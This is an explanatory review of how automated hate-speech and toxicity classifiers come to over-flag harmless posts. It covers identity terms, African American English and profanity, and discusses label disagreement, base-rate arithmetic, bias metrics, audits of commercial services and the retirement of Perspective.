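# Over-removal of harmless speech by automated content moderation, and the safeguards that limit it

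## How an automated filter comes to remove a harmless post

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on those that break them. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, count about 375 million tweets, including retweets, on one day in September 2022. No company employs enough people to read that many, so large platforms pass posts through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful".

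Classifiers miss some abusive posts and mark some harmless ones as abusive. If a platform then takes down a post that broke none of its rules, that is over-removal. Free-expression officials of the United Nations and three regional bodies warned in 2025 that moderation by AI "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quoted that warning in a 2026 review of how automation became the norm. EFF also acknowledged that automation can spare badly paid people from reading horrific material all day.

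Much of the research concerns hate speech, which attacks a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. "I hate women" is hate speech. "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is rude, but a rule against hate speech does not cover it because it does not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

### From the post to the appeal

Suppose someone writes "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter". In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) give this tweet, slightly reworded to keep its author anonymous, as an example on which readers disagreed. When the post goes up, the platform's classifier converts the text into a score. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Twitter at the time, describe the company's classifier for borderline abuse in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*.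 The classifier gave each tweet a score between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 meant that the tweet was probably abusive.

The company chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every post that scores above it. A flag marks a post as probably breaking a rule, and the platform must then decide what to do with it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system for each step: one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and another system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

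Automatic removal normally requires a very high score. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) limited it to posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation". Companies set the threshold and sometimes change it, which can change whether a post is removed even if its text and score stay the same. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

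A platform can also leave the post up and show it to fewer people. Twitter never removed a tweet because of its borderline-abuse score, but it stopped recommending tweets that scored above a threshold to people who did not follow the author. It also used the score to help rank replies and to choose which users to ask to reconsider before posting. An author whose harmless tweet scored too high would have lost readers, probably without knowing why.

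In human review, a moderator reads the post and decides whether to remove it. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that reviewers' decisions also train the classifier. The next version of the filter can therefore repeat a reviewer's mistake.

If the platform removes the post, the author can usually appeal. Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), authors keep this right while the company moves in phases towards what it calls "AI-first enforcement". If an author does not appeal, the post stays down, and the company may never find out about the mistake.

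Most studies measure flags rather than removals, because researchers can run texts through a classifier themselves but can't see what a company then decides to do. A missing post is only weak evidence that the platform removed it, since the author may have deleted it. When Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) looked up tweets five months after posting for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Twitter's records did not show who had deleted a given tweet. Some studies, such as *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, equate over-moderation with a high rate of wrongly flagged posts. That is fair for a website that deletes whatever the service flags. But if a platform sends flagged posts to reviewers, or only stops recommending them, the rate of wrong flags is a poor measure of how many harmless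 posts it removes.

### How labels become predictions

Most of the classifiers in this research are supervised, which means that they learn from examples that people have already labelled. Developers collect posts and pay annotators to label each one. They merge the annotators' answers into a single label per post, usually by majority vote, and then train a model to reproduce the labels. (A large language model, or LLM, is a general text model that can judge a post from written instructions without this training. Developers still need labelled posts to find out how often it is wrong.)

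Twitter's borderline-abuse classifier went through all these steps. Five annotators reviewed each tweet, the majority decided its label, and the model trained on 514,658 tweets, of which 47,193 were labeled "abusive".

In the simplest kind of classifier, every word has a weight. To score a post, the program adds up the weights of its words and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first. During training, the program scores a labelled post, compares the score with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Twitter's model had about 100 million adjustable numbers, and models of that size can also take account of word order and combinations of words, but the principle is the same. Any feature that tends to accompany the label "abusive" in the training data raises the score, whatever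 the reason for the association.

The filter therefore depends heavily on its labels, and labels for abuse are often subjective. Careful people who read the same post give different answers. Three of the five annotators who judged the Black Lives Matter tweet called it offensive and two did not. Both answers are reasonable, because the tweet contains a swear word, which some people find offensive in any context, but uses it to express delight and doesn't target anyone. A majority vote labels the tweet offensive and drops the two dissenting answers from the training data.

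The recorded label also depends partly on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet offensive, the majority of a random panel of five will call it inoffensive about 32% of the time.

Leonardelli and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. They excluded annotators who failed control questions, so carelessness should explain little of the remaining disagreement. The annotators were unanimous on about 43% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%. These figures overstate disagreement on ordinary posts, because the team deliberately picked many tweets on which trial classifiers had disagreed. In *HateDay*, which uses random tweets from one day, all three annotators gave the same label 93.4% of the time, but most random tweets are plainly innocuous and therefore easy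 to agree on.

For this reason, researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a score of 0.46, conventionally considered moderate, for HateXplain, a well-known hate speech dataset. Annotation guidelines, the written definitions and rules that annotators must apply, can reduce disagreement, but annotators will still disagree about some posts however the guidelines are worded.

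Disagreement among raters also affects what a score means. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. In an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, a model might predict 70% if seven in ten raters call a comment toxic. Other raters may disagree. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments, again with contested ones over-represented. Where Perspective put the likelihood of toxicity at 90%, only half of the participants agreed.

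### How a harmless word comes to predict abuse

Hateful posts are rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, annotators must read about 345 random posts to find one, so developers save money by searching where abuse is likely, such as among posts that contain certain keywords or that an older classifier scored highly. Twitter used both random and targeted sampling. In its random sample, weighted by how often people had viewed each tweet, about 2% of tweets were abusive. About 30% were abusive among the tweets it chose for a high score or a high chance of user reports.

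Targeted collection of training data can make a harmless word look like a sign of abuse. In an invented example, 10,000 posts on a platform contain the word "Muslim" and 200 of them, or 2%, are abusive. A keyword search for insults might find 150 of the abusive posts and only 50 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Even if annotators label all 200 correctly, 75% of the collected posts with the word are abusive, so a model that raises the abuse score whenever the word appears will match the labels better than one that ignores it. The filter will then give a higher score to harmless posts that contain the word, such as an invitation to a Muslim wedding.

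Perspective had a version of this problem because its training data held too few harmless comments that named a race, religion or gender. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw staff had checked the labels in the data and found them accurate. Most of the comments that used these words were in fact toxic.

Annotators can also introduce errors by mislabeling posts, and the model learns wrong labels just as it learns right ones. An annotator who does not know a dialect, or does not know that two users are friends, may mistake an affectionate remark for an insult. Yee and colleagues write that classifiers' errors are probably due in part to annotators' bias against African American English (AAE), a dialect of English common among African Americans though not confined to them.

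The two causes need different fixes. If the sample is skewed, developers can add harmless posts that contain the word, and Yee and colleagues report that this reduced the bias without much loss of performance. Adding posts does not help if the same annotators misjudge them too. Testing can also miss the annotators' errors, because developers usually test a classifier on posts labelled by the same kind of annotator. If the filter wrongly flags a friendly post in AAE and the label is wrong in the same way, the test counts the flag as correct.

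### The posts most at risk

To find out which harmless tweets their classifier penalised, Yee and colleagues trained a second, simple model to predict the first one's false alarms, and then read through the 350 words that predicted them most strongly. The list overlaps heavily with what outside researchers have found. Röttger and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test posts for hate speech classifiers, around many of the same weak points. The main types are these:

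- Neutral uses of identity terms, which are words that name a social group. Twitter's list included "gay", "Muslim", "Jewish", "Black" and "deaf". Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services they audited also relied on such words.
- Posts in a dialect, above all AAE, whose ordinary vocabulary includes words that outsiders read as hostile.
- Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use without hostility although others coined or used the word against them. Even inside the group, people differ about these. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked small panels of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about slurs aimed at their own communities, and agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, barely above chance in the worst case.
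- Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate and often repeats the hateful words in order to do so. Gligorić and colleagues, in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), found that language models misread some counter-speech as hate, and that the error depended partly on which group the post named.
- Quotation without any stance. One tweet in *HateDay* asked whether it was "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'". Annotators called it neutral, and a classifier gave it one of the highest scores for hate.
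- Profanity among friends, or in plain high spirits, as in the Black Lives Matter tweet.

Profanity deserves particular attention because it is so common. About one tweet in thirteen contains a swear word, according to figures in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). In *HateDay*, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every language, by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese. They also made up about a third of the 50 tweets, out of 20,000, that the best classifier for each language or country scored as most hateful. Some of these offensive tweets were nasty, but they did not break a rule against hate speech.

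Twitter's list also included words that rarely come up in discussions of bias, such as "Palestine", "democrat", "conservative", "feminist" and "abortion". People argue angrily about these subjects, so a filter trained on those arguments may also penalise calm discussion of the same subjects.

### Counting the errors

Researchers use a few standard measures of a filter's mistakes. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags. A false positive is a harmless post that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but a filter can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

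The number of harmless posts a filter removes for each harmful one depends partly on the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rule. The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues found a base rate of 0.29% for hate speech on Twitter, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, a million posts would include 2,900 hateful ones. This example counts the other 997,100 as harmless, though some will be rude. A filter with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag 2,320 of the hateful posts and about 19,900 of the harmless ones. Only about 10% of the roughly 22,300 flagged posts would be hateful, so a platform that deleted them all would remove more than eight harmless posts for each hateful one.

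The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the false positive rate is 0.1% and recall stays the same, the filter flags about 1,000 harmless posts, and precision rises to about 70%. The false positive rate must fall to about 0.23% for even half of the flags to be correct.

A platform can lower its false positive rate by raising the threshold, but it then misses more hateful posts with middling scores, so recall falls. The example holds recall at 80% only to keep the arithmetic clear. In practice, the best classifiers in *HateDay* did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold, in any language or country.

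The base rate also explains much of why filters do better in the laboratory. The same filter, with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 94% on a test collection in which 30% of posts are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in *HateDay* using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Classifiers averaged 87.2% on the *HateCheck* test posts, 40% on academic collections and 9.4% on the random tweets. The team also attributes the gap to the confusion of offensive posts with hateful ones and to a mismatch between the groups that academic collections cover and the groups that people attack. The rule for what counts as hate also affects the base rate. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups as hate and found an average base rate of 0.7%, at which the example filter would have a precision of 22%.

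A precision of 10% is far too low for automatic deletion but quite useful for triage, which means using the scores to decide which posts people review first. About one in ten flagged posts is hateful, compared with about one in 345 posts chosen at random.

These figures are all averages over everyone who posts, so they can hide a group that fares much worse. Suppose 950,000 of the million posts are in the majority's variety of English and 50,000 are in a minority dialect. Hate is equally rare in both and recall is 80% for each, but the false positive rate is 1.6% for the majority variety and 9.6% for the dialect. These figures are invented, and chosen to keep the overall false positive rate at 2%. Accuracy in the last row is the share of all posts, hateful and harmless, that the filter classifies correctly.

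| | Majority variety | Minority dialect | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless posts | 947,245 | 49,855 | 997,100 |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 15,156 | 4,786 | 19,942 |
| Precision | 12.7% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 90.4% | 97.9% |

Someone who writes one harmless post a day can expect about 6 flags a year if they write in the majority variety and about 35 if they write in the dialect. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because dialect posts are only a twentieth of the total. It is 97.9%, the same as if the filter had a false positive rate of 2% for everybody. Accuracy is a poor guide here in any case, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.7%.

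The remedy is to compute the false positive rate for each group separately, which requires knowing which posts belong to which group. Platforms often lack that information, and there are good reasons not to guess users' race or sexuality. At Twitter, Yee and colleagues instead compared the classifier's errors on tweets containing a given word, such as "gay" or "Muslim", with its errors on all other tweets.

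## 2016–2018: filters learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse

In the mid-2010s, few labelled collections of posts were public, so researchers who wanted to train an abuse classifier usually had to collect and label their own. Three teams released large collections in 2016 and 2017, and other researchers relied on them for years. All three searched where abuse was likely, but they asked their annotators different questions.

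### Three early collections

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) gathered 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. They found the tweets by searching for 17 terms, including a racial slur, "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets.

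The two researchers labelled the tweets themselves, using a list of 11 criteria. A tweet counted as offensive if, for example, it used a racist or sexist slur, stereotyped a minority negatively, or criticised a minority "without a well founded argument". A 25-year-old student of gender studies then reviewed their labels. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84), probably partly because she was checking existing labels rather than labelling the tweets from scratch. Most disagreements were about sexism. For instance, the researchers had labelled "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" as sexist, but she saw nothing sexist in it.

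All 1,972 racist tweets came from nine users. Using a slightly smaller copy of the data, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found in *Detection of Abusive Language* that a single account called "Vile Islam" had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two other accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore score well on this collection by learning one person's style and favourite subject. The three most frequent words in the racist tweets were "islam", "muslims" and "muslim", and fragments of those words were among the classifier's strongest signs of racism. Waseem and Hovy themselves noted that people need these words to discuss Islam at all.

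Classifiers also learned to treat words for ordinary topics as signs of abuse. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive. The team judged that no more than 5% were, so the classifier had flagged roughly two-thirds of the 500 even though they were harmless.

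Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to stop classifiers from treating every slur or swear word as hate. If annotators can only label a rap lyric full of insults as hateful or harmless, and many choose hateful, the classifier learns to treat the insulting words themselves as hateful. The team therefore gave annotators three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. The second label was meant to give the classifier thousands of examples of the same words used without hatred.

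The team started from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and drew about 25,000 tweets containing those terms from the accounts of 33,458 users. At least three workers from CrowdFlower, a site for paid piecework, labelled each tweet. The team gave them a definition of hate speech and warned them that even a very offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hateful. By majority vote, 76% of the tweets were offensive, about 17% were neither offensive nor hate speech, and only 5% were hate speech, so a filter that flagged every tweet containing a Hatebase term as hate speech would have been wrong about 19 times in 20.

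The classifier trained on these labels did much better than that, mistaking only about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones for hate. But there were about 15 offensive tweets for every hateful one, so even a 5% error rate produced many false positives, and precision for hate speech was just 44%. The classifier also rated as hateful or offensive a tweet in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor. The annotators mistakenly marked as hateful a tweet that called for a boycott of the "Redskins" team name, probably because they had skimmed it. Later researchers found that classifiers trained on this collection also penalised African American English.

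The third collection came from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took 37,611 comments at random and found that 0.9% contained personal attacks. To get more examples, they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of the block, and 16.9% of these contained attacks. At least ten CrowdFlower workers read each comment and answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Agreement among the workers was 0.45, even though the team had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

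Workers could tick a box to mark an attack as "being reported or quoted". The team did not use this answer, so a comment that quoted an insult to complain about it apparently counted as an attack.

Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and the other two at Jigsaw. Their collaboration led to Perspective, a service Jigsaw launched in February 2017. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists *The New York Times* and Spain's *El País* among the news organisations that adopted it.

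### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Early models trained on the Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to some harmless sentences, such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, investigated why. Their model was trained on 127,820 comments that annotators had labelled toxic or non-toxic, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The team listed 51 identity terms and counted how often they appeared.

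| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic share of comments with the term (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
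| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The first two columns of figures are the team's. The last follows from them by Bayes' rule, assuming that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the team's test set:

toxic share of comments with the term = (share of toxic comments with the term × 9.6%) ÷ share of all comments with the term

For "gay", that is 3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%, or about 58%. The estimates are rough because the published frequencies are rounded and some of the words are rare ("heterosexual" appeared in about 40 comments). But they show why the model behaved as it did, since treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity would be right for most of the training comments that contained the word. The type of model the team used can take account of context, but its training data had too few harmless comments with the word for it to learn the difference.

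An ordinary test would probably not have revealed the problem, because test comments drawn from the same source have the same imbalance. The team therefore wrote sentence templates and inserted each identity term in turn. Some templates were harmless ("I am a [term] person, ask me anything") and others were toxic ("I hate all [term]"). The templates produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, any difference in error rates between "gay" and "straight" had to come from the word.

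To correct this, the team added harmless text containing the terms with the worst imbalance until the toxic share of text containing each term matched that of the whole collection. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and the model was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to test whether any extra text would have helped.

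They compared the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure how unevenly the errors fell across terms, they added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. They did the same for the rate at which the model missed toxic sentences.

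| Measure | Original model | Random text added | Balancing text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Sum of gaps, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Sum of gaps, missed toxic sentences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The balancing text increased the training data by only 3.6% but cut the unevenness in false positives by 29%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The random text did not help. Most of the unevenness remained, however, and the method could only help with words that someone had thought to put on the list. Wiegand and colleagues suggested the same treatment for the football problem, but warned that their collection contained other skewed words.

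Dixon and colleagues distinguished biased scores from unfair outcomes, which depend on how a website uses the scores. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a model that scores comments too high for containing "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner than others.

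### Measuring which way the errors run

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three versions of AUC that show whether a model flags too many harmless comments about a group or misses too much abuse of it. A single bias score can't separate these problems. Each version compares harmless comments with toxic ones, but they differ in whether each set comes from the "subgroup" (comments that mention a particular group) or the "background" (all other comments).

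- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value points to missed abuse of the group.

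Suppose a model gives these invented scores to twelve comments, six of which mention gay people:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Mentions gay people | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

Within the subgroup, every toxic comment outscores every harmless one, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1, because 0.85 is higher than 0.30. BPSN AUC compares harmless subgroup comments with toxic background comments, which form nine pairs. The toxic comment has the higher score in three pairs with the 0.50 comment, two with the 0.65 comment and one with the 0.75 comment, so BPSN AUC is six out of nine, or 0.67.

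A threshold of 0.55 would classify every background comment correctly but flag two of the three harmless comments about gay people. Raising it to 0.77 would stop flagging those two but miss two of the three toxic background comments. No single threshold works for both sets, and a developer who looked only at subgroup AUC would not notice the problem.

All three AUCs equal 1 if harmless comments about a group score somewhat higher than other harmless comments but still below all the toxic ones. A website with a low threshold would still flag a larger share of the harmless comments about the group. To detect this milder problem, Borkan and colleagues added two further measures, which compare harmless comments about the group with other harmless comments, and toxic comments about the group with other toxic comments.

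The team released nearly two million labelled comments to try the measures on real text, with 450,000 of them also labelled with the groups they mention. All the measures assume that the labels are right, so they can't reveal mistakes that the model shares with its annotators.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Jigsaw retrained Perspective many times, so the early experiment can't show how well the remedy lasted. The best evidence comes from *Lost in Moderation*, an audit in which Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets: Civil Comments, a set of longer comments published by Jigsaw; HateXplain, which has short, explicit posts; SBIC, which focuses on stereotypes and implied hate; and ToxiGen, which also focuses on implied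 hate and is partly machine-written. The false positive rates varied widely.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, so its 1.2% false-positive rate there is less impressive than it looks. Its other good result was on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

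To compare groups, the auditors used pinned AUC, an older measure from Dixon and colleagues that tests a model on an equal mix of comments about one group and comments in general. It does not separate false positives from missed abuse. These are the results on Civil Comments for six of the eight groups, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Service | Women | Disabled people | Jewish people | Muslims | Black people | LGBTQIA+ people |
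|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95% | 96% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| Google | 61% | 45% | 58% | 57% | 66% | 60% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 67% | 63% | 58% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 79% | 83% | 77% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| Perspective | 94% | 95% | 93% | 89% | 87% | 86% |

Google's service had the most extreme false positive rates for particular groups, up to 99% on ToxiGen. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless sentences.

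The auditors also replaced a group's name with a majority counterpart, such as "gay" with "straight", partly using the sentence templates from 2017, and compared the scores. All five services gave higher average scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+", on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latin Americans mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

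Jigsaw's remedy, or something else it did later, seems to have had a partial, lasting effect. When the auditors read a sample of false positives, they attributed only 6% of Perspective's to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. But "gay", "queer" and "black" were still among the words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives. Slurs used without hate accounted for 23% of the sampled errors, and profanity for another 6%. Adding encyclopedia text about gay people would probably not help much with either kind of error.

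The audit has several limits. The services' categories did not match the datasets' definitions of hate, so the auditors chose the closest categories and took the highest score. Google's service also scores topics such as religion and health, so its false positive rate may depend on which categories the auditors counted, although they report that it stayed high in several configurations. Some of the supposed errors were probably correct flags, since the auditors themselves judged 13% of Perspective's sampled false positives to be hateful. The datasets were also roughly half hateful, which makes precision look better than it would on a real platform but does not affect the false positive rates. The companies may have changed their models since 2024, and the auditors could not inspect them.

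### The end of Perspective

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced, that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that the company will not help users move to another service. In 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day.

Researchers had come to depend on it too. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 compared other systems against it, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to remove toxic text from the models' training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. The service was free, fast and easy to use, and once standard tests included it, researchers had to keep using it to get comparable results.

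But the results were not always comparable, because Jigsaw updated the model without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

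Hartmann and colleagues are most worried about cases where developers used Perspective twice, first to filter a language model's training text and then to grade the finished model. If the filter wrongly removes text by or about gay people, the model learns less about how they write. Grading the model with Perspective can't detect this loss, because Perspective makes the same mistakes again, and it may even give a model that shares its biases a better score.

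Dixon and colleagues could trace the "gay" problem to its source because their model was trained on a public collection of comments, in which anyone could count the words. People outside Jigsaw could measure bias in later versions but could not trace its source, because the company did not publish who the annotators were or where all the data came from. When researchers found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, they could not tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

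This position paper acknowledges that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published more about its model than its competitors did, including the early evidence of bias. The alternatives have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open replacement, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free and closed, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without notice.

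The team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Unless Jigsaw does, researchers will be unable to run new sentences through Perspective after December, and so will be unable to do more tests of the kind that exposed its bias.

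## 2019–2024: filters flag the dialect and in-group speech of minorities

Dixon and colleagues corrected for the word "gay" by counting how often it appeared and adding harmless text that contained it. A dialect is harder to correct for because it consists of thousands of words, spellings and constructions, and annotators who don't speak it may mislabel posts written in it. In 2019 two teams tested whether classifiers disproportionately flag African American English (AAE). Neither team had access to a platform's own filter, so both trained classifiers on public collections of tweets and measured what those classifiers flagged.

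### How often classifiers flag African American English

Twitter does not record its users' race or dialect, so Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, inferred each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a program that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with location data. The program compared the tweets with census figures for the places they came from to learn which words are typical of areas where many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian people live. It estimates the probability that a new tweet is in African American English (AAE), "white-aligned" English or one of two other varieties.

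Sap and colleagues applied the program to two collections of tweets. The first has about 25,000 tweets that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues found in 2017 by searching for terms from Hatebase (the Hatebase collection). The second has about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues released in 2018 (the Founta collection). It combines a random sample with negative tweets that contain Hatebase terms, and its annotators could choose between "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and none of these.

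In both collections, annotators were more likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if the program classified it as AAE. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Hatebase collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta collection, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inferred dialect accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the first label and an eighth in the second. The label "hate speech" in the Hatebase collection had almost no correlation with AAE (−0.06).

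The team then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives on tweets it had not seen.

| Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (Hatebase collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Hate speech" (Hatebase collection) | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| "Abusive" (Founta collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| "Hateful" (Founta collection) | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are in the milder labels. If a platform had removed only the tweets that the Hatebase classifier labeled hate speech, it would have wrongly removed a smaller share of AAE tweets than of white-aligned ones. If it had also removed tweets the classifier labeled "offensive", it would have removed nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive.

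The 46.3% figure is based on few tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Hatebase collection in the same way and found that 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion were labelled "offensive" or "hate speech". Only 49 were harmless. In Sap and colleagues' tests, the Hatebase classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%) because this imbalance let it score well on AAE by flagging almost everything.

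Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on tweets not selected for abusive words. The first test used 56 million tweets, again with inferred dialect. On average, the Hatebase classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probability of abuse was 24.6% for AAE tweets and 11.4% for white-aligned tweets. The second test used 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, 374 of them African American. The gap was smaller in this test. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users, and that of "abusive" was 10.8% and 7.4%.

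Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested five datasets, including one that Davidson had helped create. They trained a simple classifier on each, with a weight for every word and short phrase, because they expected any bias to come from the data rather than the type of model. They selected two groups of users from the tweets that Blodgett's team had published, one writing mostly in "black-aligned" language and the other mostly in white-aligned language. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share that each classifier flagged.

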